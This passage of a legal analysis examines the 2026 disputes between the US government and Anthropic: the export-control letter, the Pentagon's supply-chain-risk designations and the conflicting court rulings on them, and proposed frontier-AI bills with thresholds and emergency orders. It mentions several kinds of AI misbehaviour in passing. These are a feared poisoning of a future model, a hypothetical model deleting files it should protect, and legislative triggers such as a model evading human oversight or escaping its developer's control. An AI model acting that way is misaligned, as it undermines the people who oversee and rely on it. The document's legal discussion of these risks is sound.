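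Section 4821 would have been a direct obstacle to the APA claim. The claim that Commerce had exceeded the 2018 Act was stronger, because Legion could also have pursued it as an *ultra vires* claim. Legion also argued that the models were informational materials. That argument could have mattered under section 4813(b), even though the letter did not rely on IEEPA.

No judge ruled on any of this. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on July 7 that Legion had voluntarily dropped its claims, days after news of the withdrawal. The court therefore never decided whether the withdrawal had made the case moot.

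If Legion had continued its suit, the government would have argued that there was nothing left to set aside, since the models were available again and Commerce had acted on new promises from Anthropic and a new assessment of the risk. But a defendant who stops the disputed conduct must normally show that it will not resume. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), the Supreme Court let a man continue his suit over the No Fly List after the government had removed him from it. The government had promised not to relist him based on the information it then had, but the justices unanimously found that promise too limited.

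Lutnick expressly reserved the right in his letter to restore the licence requirement. Legion would therefore have had a good argument that the case was not moot, though a judge might have doubted that Commerce would target the same models again. A plaintiff who drops a suit this early can usually file it again, so Legion could return to court if Commerce reimposed the requirement.

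## Two supply-chain-risk designations and two statutory definitions

No court ruled on the Commerce letter, but courts have ruled on both of the Pentagon's March 2026 supply-chain-risk designations. Anthropic won in California and lost in the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. Both statutes behind the designations concern what the government buys, and neither lets an agency control what a developer sells to the public.

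### The contract dispute

The parties agree on most of the history, which Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

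In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept two, one on lethal autonomous warfare and one on surveillance. It said that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible in surveillance. The Pentagon held that the government decides how to conduct lawful military operations and that no supplier should have a veto.

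On February 24, 2026, Secretary Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradict each other, because the Act would have treated Anthropic as essential to national security and the designation treated it as a danger.

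Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Act, so no court has decided whether he could have. The Act's power to prioritise defence orders might not have been enough, because Anthropic objected to the terms of use, and Commerce regulations generally let a supplier refuse an order from a buyer who will not meet its usual terms of sale.

Anthropic refused on February 26. The next day President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then posted on X that he was directing his department to designate the company, and that no business working with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". The formal designations followed in two letters. Mondaq's *Two Courts, Two Postures* (2026) reports that Hegseth signed both on the same day.

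### "An adversary" and "any person"

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Defence authorization act for 2011 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who can use it | The Pentagon | Agencies across the federal government |
| Who creates the risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| What they may do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
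| What they may do it to | National security systems | Information technology that agencies buy |
| How a company challenges it | Ordinary lawsuit in a district court | Petition to the D.C. Circuit |

Under either statute, the Secretary must also find that excluding the supplier is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available.

The last words of the two lists, "subvert" and "manipulate", matter most. Subverting a system means undermining it, but a person can manipulate something without meaning any harm, as a pilot does with the controls of a plane.

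Two courts considered the same dispute because challenges to the two designations take different routes to court. *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination* (Hickey, 2026) explains that under the 2018 Act, a company has 60 days from the notice of its exclusion to petition the D.C. Circuit. The D.C. Circuit was therefore not reviewing Lin's decision, and neither court had to follow the other.

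### Why the California judge ruled for Anthropic

Lin first considered Hegseth's ban on contractors doing business with Anthropic. Section 3252 lets the Secretary exclude a supplier from contracts for national security systems and from supplying certain technology that goes into them. It does not cover equipment that a contractor buys only incidentally. Hegseth's order would have barred an aircraft manufacturer from using Claude even to write its staff newsletter.

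The government conceded that no statute supported this part of the order. It argued that the post was not a final agency action that a court could review, because Hegseth lacked the power to order this and so could not have meant what he wrote. Lin rejected this argument because it would let an agency escape review whenever it exceeded its authority. Hegseth had issued the order as head of the department, it took effect immediately, and he had never withdrawn it. The department could also have enforced it quietly by denying new contracts to companies that ignored it. An agency's social media post can therefore be a final action if it imposes obligations on people.

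The designation itself fit section 3252 more closely, but Lin found that Anthropic did not meet the definition. The department's case relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who was also negotiating the contract. He argued that Anthropic's terms gave it an "operational veto" over the military, and that this made it a supply chain risk.

Lin held that the definition concerns covert acts and hacking, and a supplier that openly states which uses it will not allow is doing neither. She cited a 2010 Senate report showing that Congress was worried about suppliers introducing counterfeit or malicious code. The Pentagon's own early reading of the statute also counted against it. Lin noted that its 2012 instructions described the threat as coming from "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements".

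The government's account of the danger also changed. Michael's memo warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or alter its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic then submitted evidence that it cannot access a model once the military has deployed it, and that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before it replaces the old one. The government did not dispute this. It argued instead that it no longer trusted Anthropic and that the company might secretly "poison" a future model.

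Lin replied that many software suppliers could try to hide something harmful in an update, and that Anthropic differed only in having asked questions and publicly defended its terms. She saw no "articulable basis" for expecting sabotage from that. She called the government's reading "breathtakingly broad" because it would let the Secretary designate any supplier he found too difficult to trust. The department itself did not seem to fear sabotage much either. The day after Hegseth's determination, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that they were "very close" to agreement on a contract.

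She also found several procedural errors. Hegseth had stated that no less intrusive measure was available, but nothing in the record showed that anyone had considered one. His letters to Congress left out the discussion of alternatives that the statute requires. The department's regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence, but the assessment came from Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. The Pentagon could correct these errors in a new designation, but an open disagreement over contract terms would still not be sabotage.

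Lin also held that the government had unconstitutionally retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The D.C. Circuit rejected both claims in the case before it.

Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty the military faces when an essential AI supplier keeps control over lawful uses of its product. That uncertainty is a serious reason to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to call the company an adversary, as section 3252 requires.

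### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

Section 4713 does not mention an adversary, so the D.C. Circuit had to decide whether Anthropic was a person who might "otherwise manipulate" Claude. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for himself and Judge Neomi Rao, held that Anthropic was. According to the National Law Review, he reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude's design and operation by training it, because the training builds in restrictions that prevent Claude from doing certain tasks.

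Anthropic argued that "sabotage" and "maliciously" show that the whole definition requires a bad motive. Katsas answered that "manipulate" appears in two parts of the definition and does not always imply bad intent. Anthropic's petition for rehearing quotes him as reading "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control", so that the statute "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*).

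Under this reading, the court found it sufficient that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory provide updates, even though the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains. The court also cited occasions when Claude had refused government requests, although Anthropic had since resolved the problems. The California record describes one such incident in 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version.

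A comparison of the two statutes supports Katsas. Congress already had the older definition when it wrote the 2018 Act, and it replaced "an adversary" with "any person" and "subvert" with "manipulate". Courts usually assume that a change in wording reflects a change in meaning.

But on his reading, some of the other words add little to the definition. If "manipulate" covers any deliberate shaping of a product, Congress had no need to mention a person who "maliciously" introduces an unwanted function, because the definition would cover that person with or without malice. Every supplier also arranges and controls the design of its products, so a company that makes its database refuse to export records without a password has manipulated it in this sense. The definition requires the manipulation to affect how someone can use the product, but the password requirement does that too.

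The two courts also focused on different restrictions. Lin found that the limits on military use were purely contractual and that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them. Katsas relied on restrictions created by training. Both kinds exist, but the parties had disagreed about the contractual ones. Most developers train their models to refuse some requests, so Katsas's reading could cover a developer that had never had a dispute with the Pentagon.

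Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented on whether Anthropic met the definition. The summary in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* says she argued that the company "did fall" within it, but this appears to be a slip for "did not", since the majority held that it did. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes her as saying at the oral argument in May, "For the life of me, I don’t see any evidence of maliciousness". Whitford (2026), *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*, quotes another of her remarks in its title. The lack of evidence of malice should have decided the case if the statute requires malice, but it made no difference on the majority's reading.

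### How much each court deferred

Lin's 59-page order cites neither *Loper Bright* nor the major questions doctrine. She still interpreted the statute independently, as *Loper Bright* requires, using its text, history and structure. The government asked her to defer to its predictions about supply chain risk, which it described as a matter of expertise. She answered that the definition was not met "even according maximum deference", because the government had given no concrete reason to predict sabotage.

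According to the National Law Review, the D.C. Circuit also based its interpretation on the plain meaning of the words. It deferred more to the Pentagon in assessing the danger. Katsas wrote that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's responsibility, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse.

The same three judges were similarly cautious in April, when they refused to suspend the designation while the case continued. They weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against the risk of judges managing how the military obtains AI during a war. Their order did not decide whether the designation was lawful. According to Mondaq, the judges accepted that Anthropic would suffer some irreparable harm because it could not recover damages from the government later.

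The courts also treated procedural mistakes differently. Lin would not presume that a proper process would have led to the same decision. The D.C. Circuit found the mistakes in its case harmless because an earlier chance to respond "would not have affected" Hegseth's decision, as quoted in Anthropic's petition.

Most of the disagreement still comes from the definitions. Section 3252 required the government to have a reason to believe that Anthropic might become a saboteur, and it had almost no evidence of that. Under section 4713 as Katsas read it, the government mainly had to show that Anthropic shapes how Claude behaves, which nobody disputes. A judge who deferred to the Pentagon on every fact could still have ruled for Anthropic under section 3252, while a judge sceptical of the Pentagon might have struggled to do so under section 4713.

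The major questions doctrine would probably not have changed either result. Some signs of a major question were present, since Lawfare calls the section 3252 designation unprecedented and the dispute was politically charged. But choosing what the military buys is the Pentagon's normal work, and a loss of several billion dollars to one company is small compared with the $430 billion student loan plan. The government could also argue that the doctrine applies with less force to national security statutes. Like Roberts in *West Virginia*, Lin worried about how far the government's theory would extend, but she relied on ordinary statutory interpretation.

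### From buying a model to regulating its release

Like a private customer, the government can generally choose its suppliers. Even under Lin's ruling, the Pentagon can end its contracts with Anthropic and use another company's models. She also rejected a claim that Trump needed specific authority from Congress to tell agencies to stop using Claude, finding that Anthropic had not shown that he clearly exceeded his own constitutional powers.

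The legal difficulty grows as the government tries to control more than its own purchases. An agency needs a statute such as section 4713, or suitable contract terms, to keep a model out of its contractors' work. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld stops contractors from using Claude in their work for the Pentagon. Hegseth's post had tried to stop them from using it for other customers too, but the designation does not do that. Lin distinguished the government's power as a customer from its power to govern, and wrote that "Broader regulation of activity is a classic exercise of sovereign power".

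Neither statute covers sales to people who do no business with the government. The section 4713 designation was in force when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, but the administration turned to export-control law when it wanted to stop that release.

Exclusion from government work can still hurt a developer's other business. Anthropic estimated that if all the measures against it stood, it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar customers, and several billion dollars of its total revenue in 2026. More than 100 business customers contacted it with concerns. One partner with a multi-million-dollar contract switched to a competitor's model for Food and Drug Administration work unrelated to defence. A developer might delay a release to avoid losses like these, even if no statute lets the government order the delay. The threat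 would matter much less to a company that sells only to consumers.

Suppose the government went further and bought only from developers that submit every new model for approval before releasing it to anyone. The supply-chain statutes would not support this rule, because releasing a model to the public does not manipulate the copy the government bought. The government would have to rely on its general power to set purchasing policy.

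President Biden tested that power in 2021, when he used a 1949 law on economical and efficient purchasing to require federal contractors to have their staff vaccinated against COVID-19. Appeals courts in Atlanta and New Orleans treated this as a major question and ruled against him. The Ninth Circuit disagreed in 2023, partly because the government was acting as a customer, but it vacated its decision after Biden withdrew the requirement. An approval rule for AI models would be harder to defend because it would control what a developer sells to customers other than the government, and the government could protect itself by testing only the models it buys.

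Section 4713 is more promising than section 3252 for an agency that wants to keep an unsafe model off its own networks. Suppose tests show that a model sometimes deletes files it should protect, because of an accident in training. Lin's reading of section 3252 would exclude this case because no adversary sabotaged the model. Katsas treated training as manipulation and considered the motive irrelevant, so an agency might be able to designate the model under section 4713. The developer could reply that manipulation must be deliberate. Even if the agency won, the designation would protect only the government and the work contractors do for it.

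### Further review

On October 13, 2026, Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, before either the same three judges or the full court. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the majority turned a law about hostile foreign actors into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor", and that Hegseth bypassed the statute's protections for notice and response. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports the company's warning that the government could punish other US businesses for refusing the Pentagon's demands.

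The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* partly shares this concern. It says the ruling may let agencies use the Act against domestic suppliers whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

Former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former national security officials and a group of Catholic theologians supported the request for rehearing (Foretek, *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic*, 2026). Foretek's *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026) reports that the America First Policy Institute, a Trump-aligned think tank, cited Anthropic's own statements about the dangers of frontier AI in support of the Pentagon. On November 18 the government urged the full court to refuse rehearing, saying that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny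 Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). That position is hard to reconcile with a definition that could cover most AI developers.

In the California case, the government appealed Lin's preliminary order to the Ninth Circuit in April, but both sides agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin has since granted a permanent injunction. That injunction does not affect the section 4713 designation, so defence contractors must still keep Claude out of their Pentagon work while the request for rehearing is pending.

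## How a statute could authorize designation expressly

Agencies have so far had to argue that statutes written for other purposes cover AI models. Congress could settle that question by creating a category for models or their developers, naming the official who applies it and specifying the legal consequences of designation. It did this for large financial companies in 2010, and members of the House have written several AI bills since June 2026. The wording of such a law affects how much of a designation a court could still question and how soon the category would become outdated as the technology changes.

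### Designating financial companies

In the 2008 financial crisis, companies that were not banks, such as the insurer AIG, threatened the whole financial system. Congress responded with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. Section 113 lets the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a committee of regulators led by the Treasury Secretary, place a "nonbank financial company" under Federal Reserve supervision. The Council has ten voting members. Two-thirds of those in office, including the Treasury Secretary, must support a designation, and they cannot delegate the decision.

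The Council must determine that financial distress at the company, or the nature, size or interconnectedness of its activities, "could pose a threat to the financial stability of the United States". It must consider ten specific factors, such as how much the company has borrowed, how closely it is tied to other large financial companies and whether another agency already regulates it, plus any other risk-related factors that the Council "deems appropriate".

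The company first receives a written explanation and has 30 days to ask for a hearing, although the Council can skip this step in an emergency. After a final decision, the company has 30 days to sue in a federal district court, which may consider only whether the designation was arbitrary and capricious. The Council must also reconsider each designation every year.

A company that the Financial Stability Oversight Council designates must meet stricter standards for capital, liquidity and risk management, and write a plan for winding itself up if it fails. The designation therefore has clear legal consequences, whereas those of a label issued under the FTC's bare power to "classify corporations" would be open to dispute. The Council must still justify each designation. In 2016 a federal judge rescinded its designation of the insurer MetLife, partly because the Council had ignored what it would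 cost the company.

The Council could not use section 113 to designate a general-purpose AI developer, even if the developer threatened the financial system. If most large banks relied on the same AI model for lending decisions, for example, a flaw in it could make them all fail together. But the Council can designate only a company "predominantly engaged in financial activities", which means that those activities account for at least 85 percent of its revenue or its assets. A developer with $20 billion in annual revenue and few financial assets would have to earn at least $17 billion from financial activities. A specialist firm whose software only processed financial data might qualify, because banking rules treat that as a financial activity. For a general-purpose developer's model, the Council could only recommend that bank regulators tighten the rules on how banks use it.

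Congress set the 85 percent figure itself but told the Federal Reserve to write rules for applying the test. An AI statute could divide the work the same way.

### The June draft and the FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. It defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. A "frontier developer" must also have had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, and a "large frontier developer" more than $500 million. The section that sets these thresholds does not authorize any official to change them.

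The main duties would fall on large developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), they would have to publish a framework explaining how they identify catastrophic risks and protect their models' weights. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) adds that they would have to hire licensed auditors every six months and disclose their risk assessments before releasing a new model. Violations could cost $1 million a day. The transparency and auditing duties would expire after three years unless Congress renewed them, so Congress would soon have a reason to look at the numbers again.

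The revenue test left a gap, because a new company could raise billions of dollars and train a very powerful model before selling anything, and the draft would not treat it as a frontier developer.

Obernolte and Trahan moved the safety provisions into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which they introduced as H.R. 9925 on July 23. It keeps the threshold of 10^26 operations but counts anyone who has trained such a model, or started to, as a frontier developer. Two higher tiers depend on revenue and spending over the previous 36 months:

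- A large frontier developer has more than $50 million in revenue and has spent at least $1 billion on developing AI.
- A very large frontier developer has more than $5 billion in revenue and has spent at least $10 billion.

The bill's coverage depends on computation and money. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, is therefore not quite right to describe it as setting duties according to what a system can do.

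Every frontier developer would have to publish a report on each new model at release and tell the Commerce Department about serious safety incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework and undergo an annual audit. They could not develop or operate a frontier model without filing a disclosure statement and paying a fee. This filing requirement resembles a licence, but the bill gives officials no grounds for refusing a complete statement. Very large developers would have to hire a government-licensed auditor, an "independent verification organization", to assess whether their safeguards are adequate.

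The bill assigns most of this work to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, an online critique, points out that the bill mentions the position only in its definitions. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for a Commerce Department centre and let it pay technical experts more than normal government salaries. A court would probably accept the Under Secretary's authority, but an office without money or specialists would struggle to compile the records that judges expect.

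### A threshold that can only rise

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary change the computing, revenue and spending thresholds by rule, after public comment. Each threshold must be set at the level "best calculated" to include the models and developers that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not. The Under Secretary must account for more efficient algorithms and hardware, training costs and inflation, and review the thresholds at least every two years. Any change takes effect at least 180 days after publication.

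But the Under Secretary may only increase the thresholds. This protects smaller companies as computing becomes cheaper, and it reassures developers that officials cannot extend the Act to them by rule. It also prevents the Under Secretary from lowering a threshold when the criteria support doing so. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 1.6 × 10^26 operations to produce in 2026, and better methods halve the requirement each year. By 2027 a developer could produce it with 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below the threshold.

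The clause also mistakenly refers to "subsection (l)" and other lettered parts of the definitions section, which numbers its definitions. The letters match the numbers by position in the alphabet, so *l*, the twelfth letter, corresponds to "frontier model," the twelfth definition. A court would probably correct such an obvious error, but Congress would be wise to fix it before a developer can exploit it in litigation.

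The bill also does not settle whether a small company becomes a frontier developer by training someone else's frontier model a little further for legal work, the example from the earlier discussion of *Loper Bright*. It might, after only a few days of work, because the total computation counts both the original training and later changes. A judge could instead decide that a company has "trained" a frontier model only if it did most of the computation itself. The Under Secretary must write criteria for which changes are "substantial", but the bill does not clearly delegate the question of who trained the model.

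### Emergency orders on named models

Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a particular model's development, release or internal use after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must do this in one of several listed ways, such as giving help with a biological weapon beyond what is publicly available, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

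The Secretary could begin with a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem. The developer could ask for a hearing within ten days. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it by making new findings. Either kind of order would also cover modified versions of the model and, in general, later models trained largely on its outputs. A violation could cost $10 million a day, and a willful one could bring ten years in prison.

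Any court would easily find clear authorization in this bill. The disputes would be about the limits of the power, especially the meaning of "imminent". The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk". Read literally, this requires the risk to be present, but the harm could be years away. That would let the Secretary suspend almost any model that met the ordinary definition of catastrophic risk. A developer would argue that this reading makes the word "imminent" pointless. The court reviewing a final order would decide that question independently, because it may set the order aside if it is "not in accordance with law".

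A provisional order would be much harder to challenge, because no court could review it, except on constitutional grounds, until the Secretary issued a final order. The June 2026 export-control requirement on Anthropic's models lasted 18 days. If the Secretary had imposed it through a provisional order under this bill and withdrawn the order after the same period, the developer might never have been able to ask a court whether the order complied with the Act.

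In return, developers would get an exclusivity clause, making section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because it presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No other statute could supply that power unless it expressly referred to section 8. Had the clause been in force, Commerce could not have relied on such a risk to justify its June letter under export-control law, but it could have cited another reason, such as foreign military intelligence. The clause covers actions taken "in whole or in substantial part" because of the risk, so a court would sometimes have to work out the government's real motive.

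### Letting Commerce set the test

The *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), from Texas Republican Representative Nathaniel Moran, would give the Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set "capability or other thresholds" for models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety, and to designate those models and developers as covered. The bill itself contains no computing threshold.

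A covered developer would have to report certain events within seven days, such as a model trying to evade human oversight, the theft of its weights, or evidence that it could help people make chemical weapons. When setting the thresholds, the Secretary would have to give particular weight to whether a model can do things like evade oversight or help make such weapons, so the test for coverage would closely match the purpose of the reporting duty. A developer could face a penalty of up to $2 million for each day it broke the rules.

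The bill would give the Secretary much more freedom than the FRONTIER Act would, but less power over each developer. It does not let the Secretary block a release. Officials generally could not use a developer's report to regulate or penalize that developer, although they could use the information to prevent a risk to national security or public safety.

### The bills after the November elections

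Congress had not enacted any of these proposals by the start of December 2026. Saxena reports that Obernolte said in September he hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a House vote on a combined AI package in December. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won at least 259 House seats and 56 in the Senate in the elections, and will take control of both chambers in January.

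Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that her version would require more incident reporting and add disclosure and audit duties for AI systems that help build their successors. It would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer have released an outline of a separate proposal, the SAFE AI Act. The Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the release of catastrophically risky models.

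Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. The new majorities fall short of the two-thirds of each chamber needed to override a veto by themselves. In the meantime, the failed bills could make it harder for agencies to claim authority under existing law. Chief Justice Roberts relied on rejected bills in *West Virginia*, and a developer could cite the FRONTIER Act as evidence that Congress considered giving Commerce the power to suspend models and did not do so.

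### California's number

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025 (SB 53) sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26 operations. It places the heaviest duties, including publishing a safety framework, on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The California Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

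The federal drafters borrowed from SB 53. Its definition of "catastrophic risk", as published on the legal website Counsel Stack, uses almost the same words as the FRONTIER Act's, including the figures of 50 people and $1 billion.

Earlier federal bills also kept the final decision with legislators. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* combined the 10^26 threshold with a requirement that the model be broadly capable or designed for sensitive fields such as biology. The Commerce Department would have sent Congress any recommended changes at least every two years. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a later bill under which the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. A joint resolution must pass both chambers and go to the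 President, so this differs little from passing a new law.

Leaving changes to legislators avoids any dispute over delegation, but it suits California better than the federal government. One party has long controlled both houses of California's legislature, which can amend a number in a statute in an ordinary session, while Congress often takes years to revise a technical statute.

An outdated federal compute threshold would matter more under the FRONTIER Act because the bill would also displace state law. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53 and similar laws in New York and Illinois as targets of the bill. States could not impose new catastrophic-risk disclosure, auditing or incident-reporting duties on AI developers. That restriction covers developers of any "AI model", while the federal duties apply only above 10^26 operations. The developer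 of a dangerous model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations could therefore be subject to neither the federal duties nor any state law of this kind.

### Three definitions compared

A definition alone would not support the hypothetical licensing order, so suppose Congress also enacts this sentence: "No person may release a covered model without the Secretary's approval." Congress could then define "covered model" by a fixed threshold, such as 10^26 operations, or by a capability test that covers any model the Secretary finds can give substantial help in making a biological weapon or attacking critical infrastructure. It could also set the initial threshold at 10^26 operations and let the Secretary change it by rule, using stated criteria.

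| Definition | Clear authorization? | What a judge could still question | Risk of becoming outdated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold | Yes | Mainly how to count operations | High |
| Capability test | Yes, for the named capabilities | The meaning of the test and the evidence about each model | Low, although the tests themselves would need replacing |
| Threshold the agency can update | Yes, within the criteria | Whether a new number fits the criteria and has adequate reasons behind it | Moderate |

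The fixed threshold is the safest in court, because Congress, unlike an agency, does not have to justify its figures under the APA. A judge might still have to decide some questions about counting, such as whether the total for a small model trained on a large model's answers includes the computation used to produce those answers.

A statutory threshold based on training compute can cover harmless models as large training runs become common, while also missing dangerous ones as training becomes more efficient.

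The capability test follows the danger much more closely and would still make sense if developers abandoned today's training methods. But it would produce more litigation. A judge would decide what "substantial help" means, and whether to compare the model with a search engine or with an expert adviser. Courts would defer more to the Secretary's reading of test results. Developers would also lose the main advantage of a computing threshold, which is knowing before training whether it will cover a model.

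Under the third definition, the Secretary would have to defend each new number but not the original one. A court might also hold the Secretary to the original meaning of "model", as the Sixth Circuit did with the FCC's definition in the mobile broadband ruling. Congress could reduce that risk by stating that "model" includes systems unlike those in use when it passed the law.

A statute could use a computing threshold for some duties and a capability test for others. Filing a report is a small burden, so it matters less if the threshold sometimes covers a harmless model. A ban on release is burdensome enough to justify requiring a finding about the particular model. The FRONTIER Act roughly follows this plan, using computation to decide who must report and a finding of danger to decide which models the Secretary can stop.

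### How much Congress can hand over

The widest clause considered earlier, which covers any "frontier model, as defined by the Secretary by rule", would easily satisfy the major questions doctrine. But it might violate the nondelegation doctrine, which requires Congress to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when it uses a power, however clearly Congress granted it. A law that let the Secretary restrict any model for any reason would probably be unconstitutional because it would provide no such principle.

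The Supreme Court has rarely enforced this limit. In 1935 it struck down two statutes for giving away too much power, and it has struck down none on that ground since. Its latest major decision on the subject, *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), concerned a fund that subsidizes telephone and internet service for rural areas, schools, libraries and people on low incomes. Telecommunications companies pay into the fund at a rate the FCC adjusts every quarter. The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires the FCC to collect enough to make support for these services "sufficient" but sets no maximum. A federal appeals court in New Orleans held the scheme unconstitutional.

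The Supreme Court reversed by six votes to three. Justice Kagan wrote that Congress must make clear both the general policy an agency should pursue and the boundaries of its power, and that a greater power needs more guidance. She found both in the 1996 law. She read "sufficient" to mean that the FCC may raise neither less nor more than the programme needs. The Act also identifies who should benefit and what kinds of service the FCC may subsidize. The challengers wanted a numerical limit on how much the FCC could raise, but Kagan pointed out that Congress could meet that demand by setting a limit too high to have any effect.

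The criteria in the FRONTIER Act would probably pass this test. The Under Secretary must include models that present catastrophic risk and exclude those that do not, which limits the choice in both directions, much as "sufficient" does. The bill also defines catastrophic risk in detail. Moran's standard of "significant risks" to national security or public safety is looser, but it supports only a reporting duty. It would be more open to legal challenge if it let the Secretary forbid releases.

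*Consumers' Research* also bears on the private auditors in the FRONTIER Act. The challengers argued that the FCC had given its power to a private company that estimates the fund's costs. The Court rejected that argument because the company only advises and the FCC makes the decision. The auditors would likewise recommend changes, and refer an imminent danger to the Secretary within 72 hours, but only the Secretary could suspend a model.

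The Court may not always be this permissive. Justice Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justices Thomas and Alito, and objected that the FCC was in effect deciding the size of a tax. Hickman and Wildermuth ask whether the reference to "constitutional limits" in *Loper Bright* means the Court plans to reconsider the nondelegation doctrine. But Gorsuch's approach leaves room for a well-drafted AI law. In *Gundy v. United States* (2019), he accepted that Congress may set a policy and let officials fill in the details, or make a rule depend on facts that officials find. A computing threshold that changes with the evidence about dangerous models could fit that description.

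The choice of official may matter too. Justice Kavanaugh joined the majority in *Consumers' Research* but wrote separately that the nondelegation doctrine has a smaller role in national security and foreign policy, and that giving power to independent agencies raises additional concerns. A statute about national security threats that gives the power to the Secretary of Commerce would therefore be easier to defend before him than one that gives it to a new independent AI commission.

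### Keeping a definition current

Critics of precise definitions worry that developers will outgrow them or design around them. Congress faced this problem in the 1980s with designer drugs. It had listed illegal substances by their chemical composition, so chemists could alter a molecule slightly and sell a legal drug with similar effects. By the time officials had added the new drug to the list through the normal process, the chemists could have moved on to another.

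Congress responded in 1984 by letting the Attorney General ban a new drug temporarily if this was "necessary to avoid an imminent hazard to the public safety". The Attorney General had to consider the drug's pattern of abuse and its risk to public health, among other things. In *Touby v. United States* (1991), a couple convicted of making a drug called Euphoria argued that Congress had delegated too much power. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, even though violating a temporary ban could lead to prison.

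*Touby* supports the view that Congress can write a precise definition and delegate the updates. It also supports something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders, with one reservation. The drug law barred direct court challenges to a temporary ban, but the justices noted that a defendant could still contest the ban when prosecuted. The FRONTIER Act would make it a crime to violate a provisional order while denying courts jurisdiction to review that order until a final one exists. A judge might have to read the bill as allowing the defence available in *Touby*, or else consider whether the restriction is constitutional.

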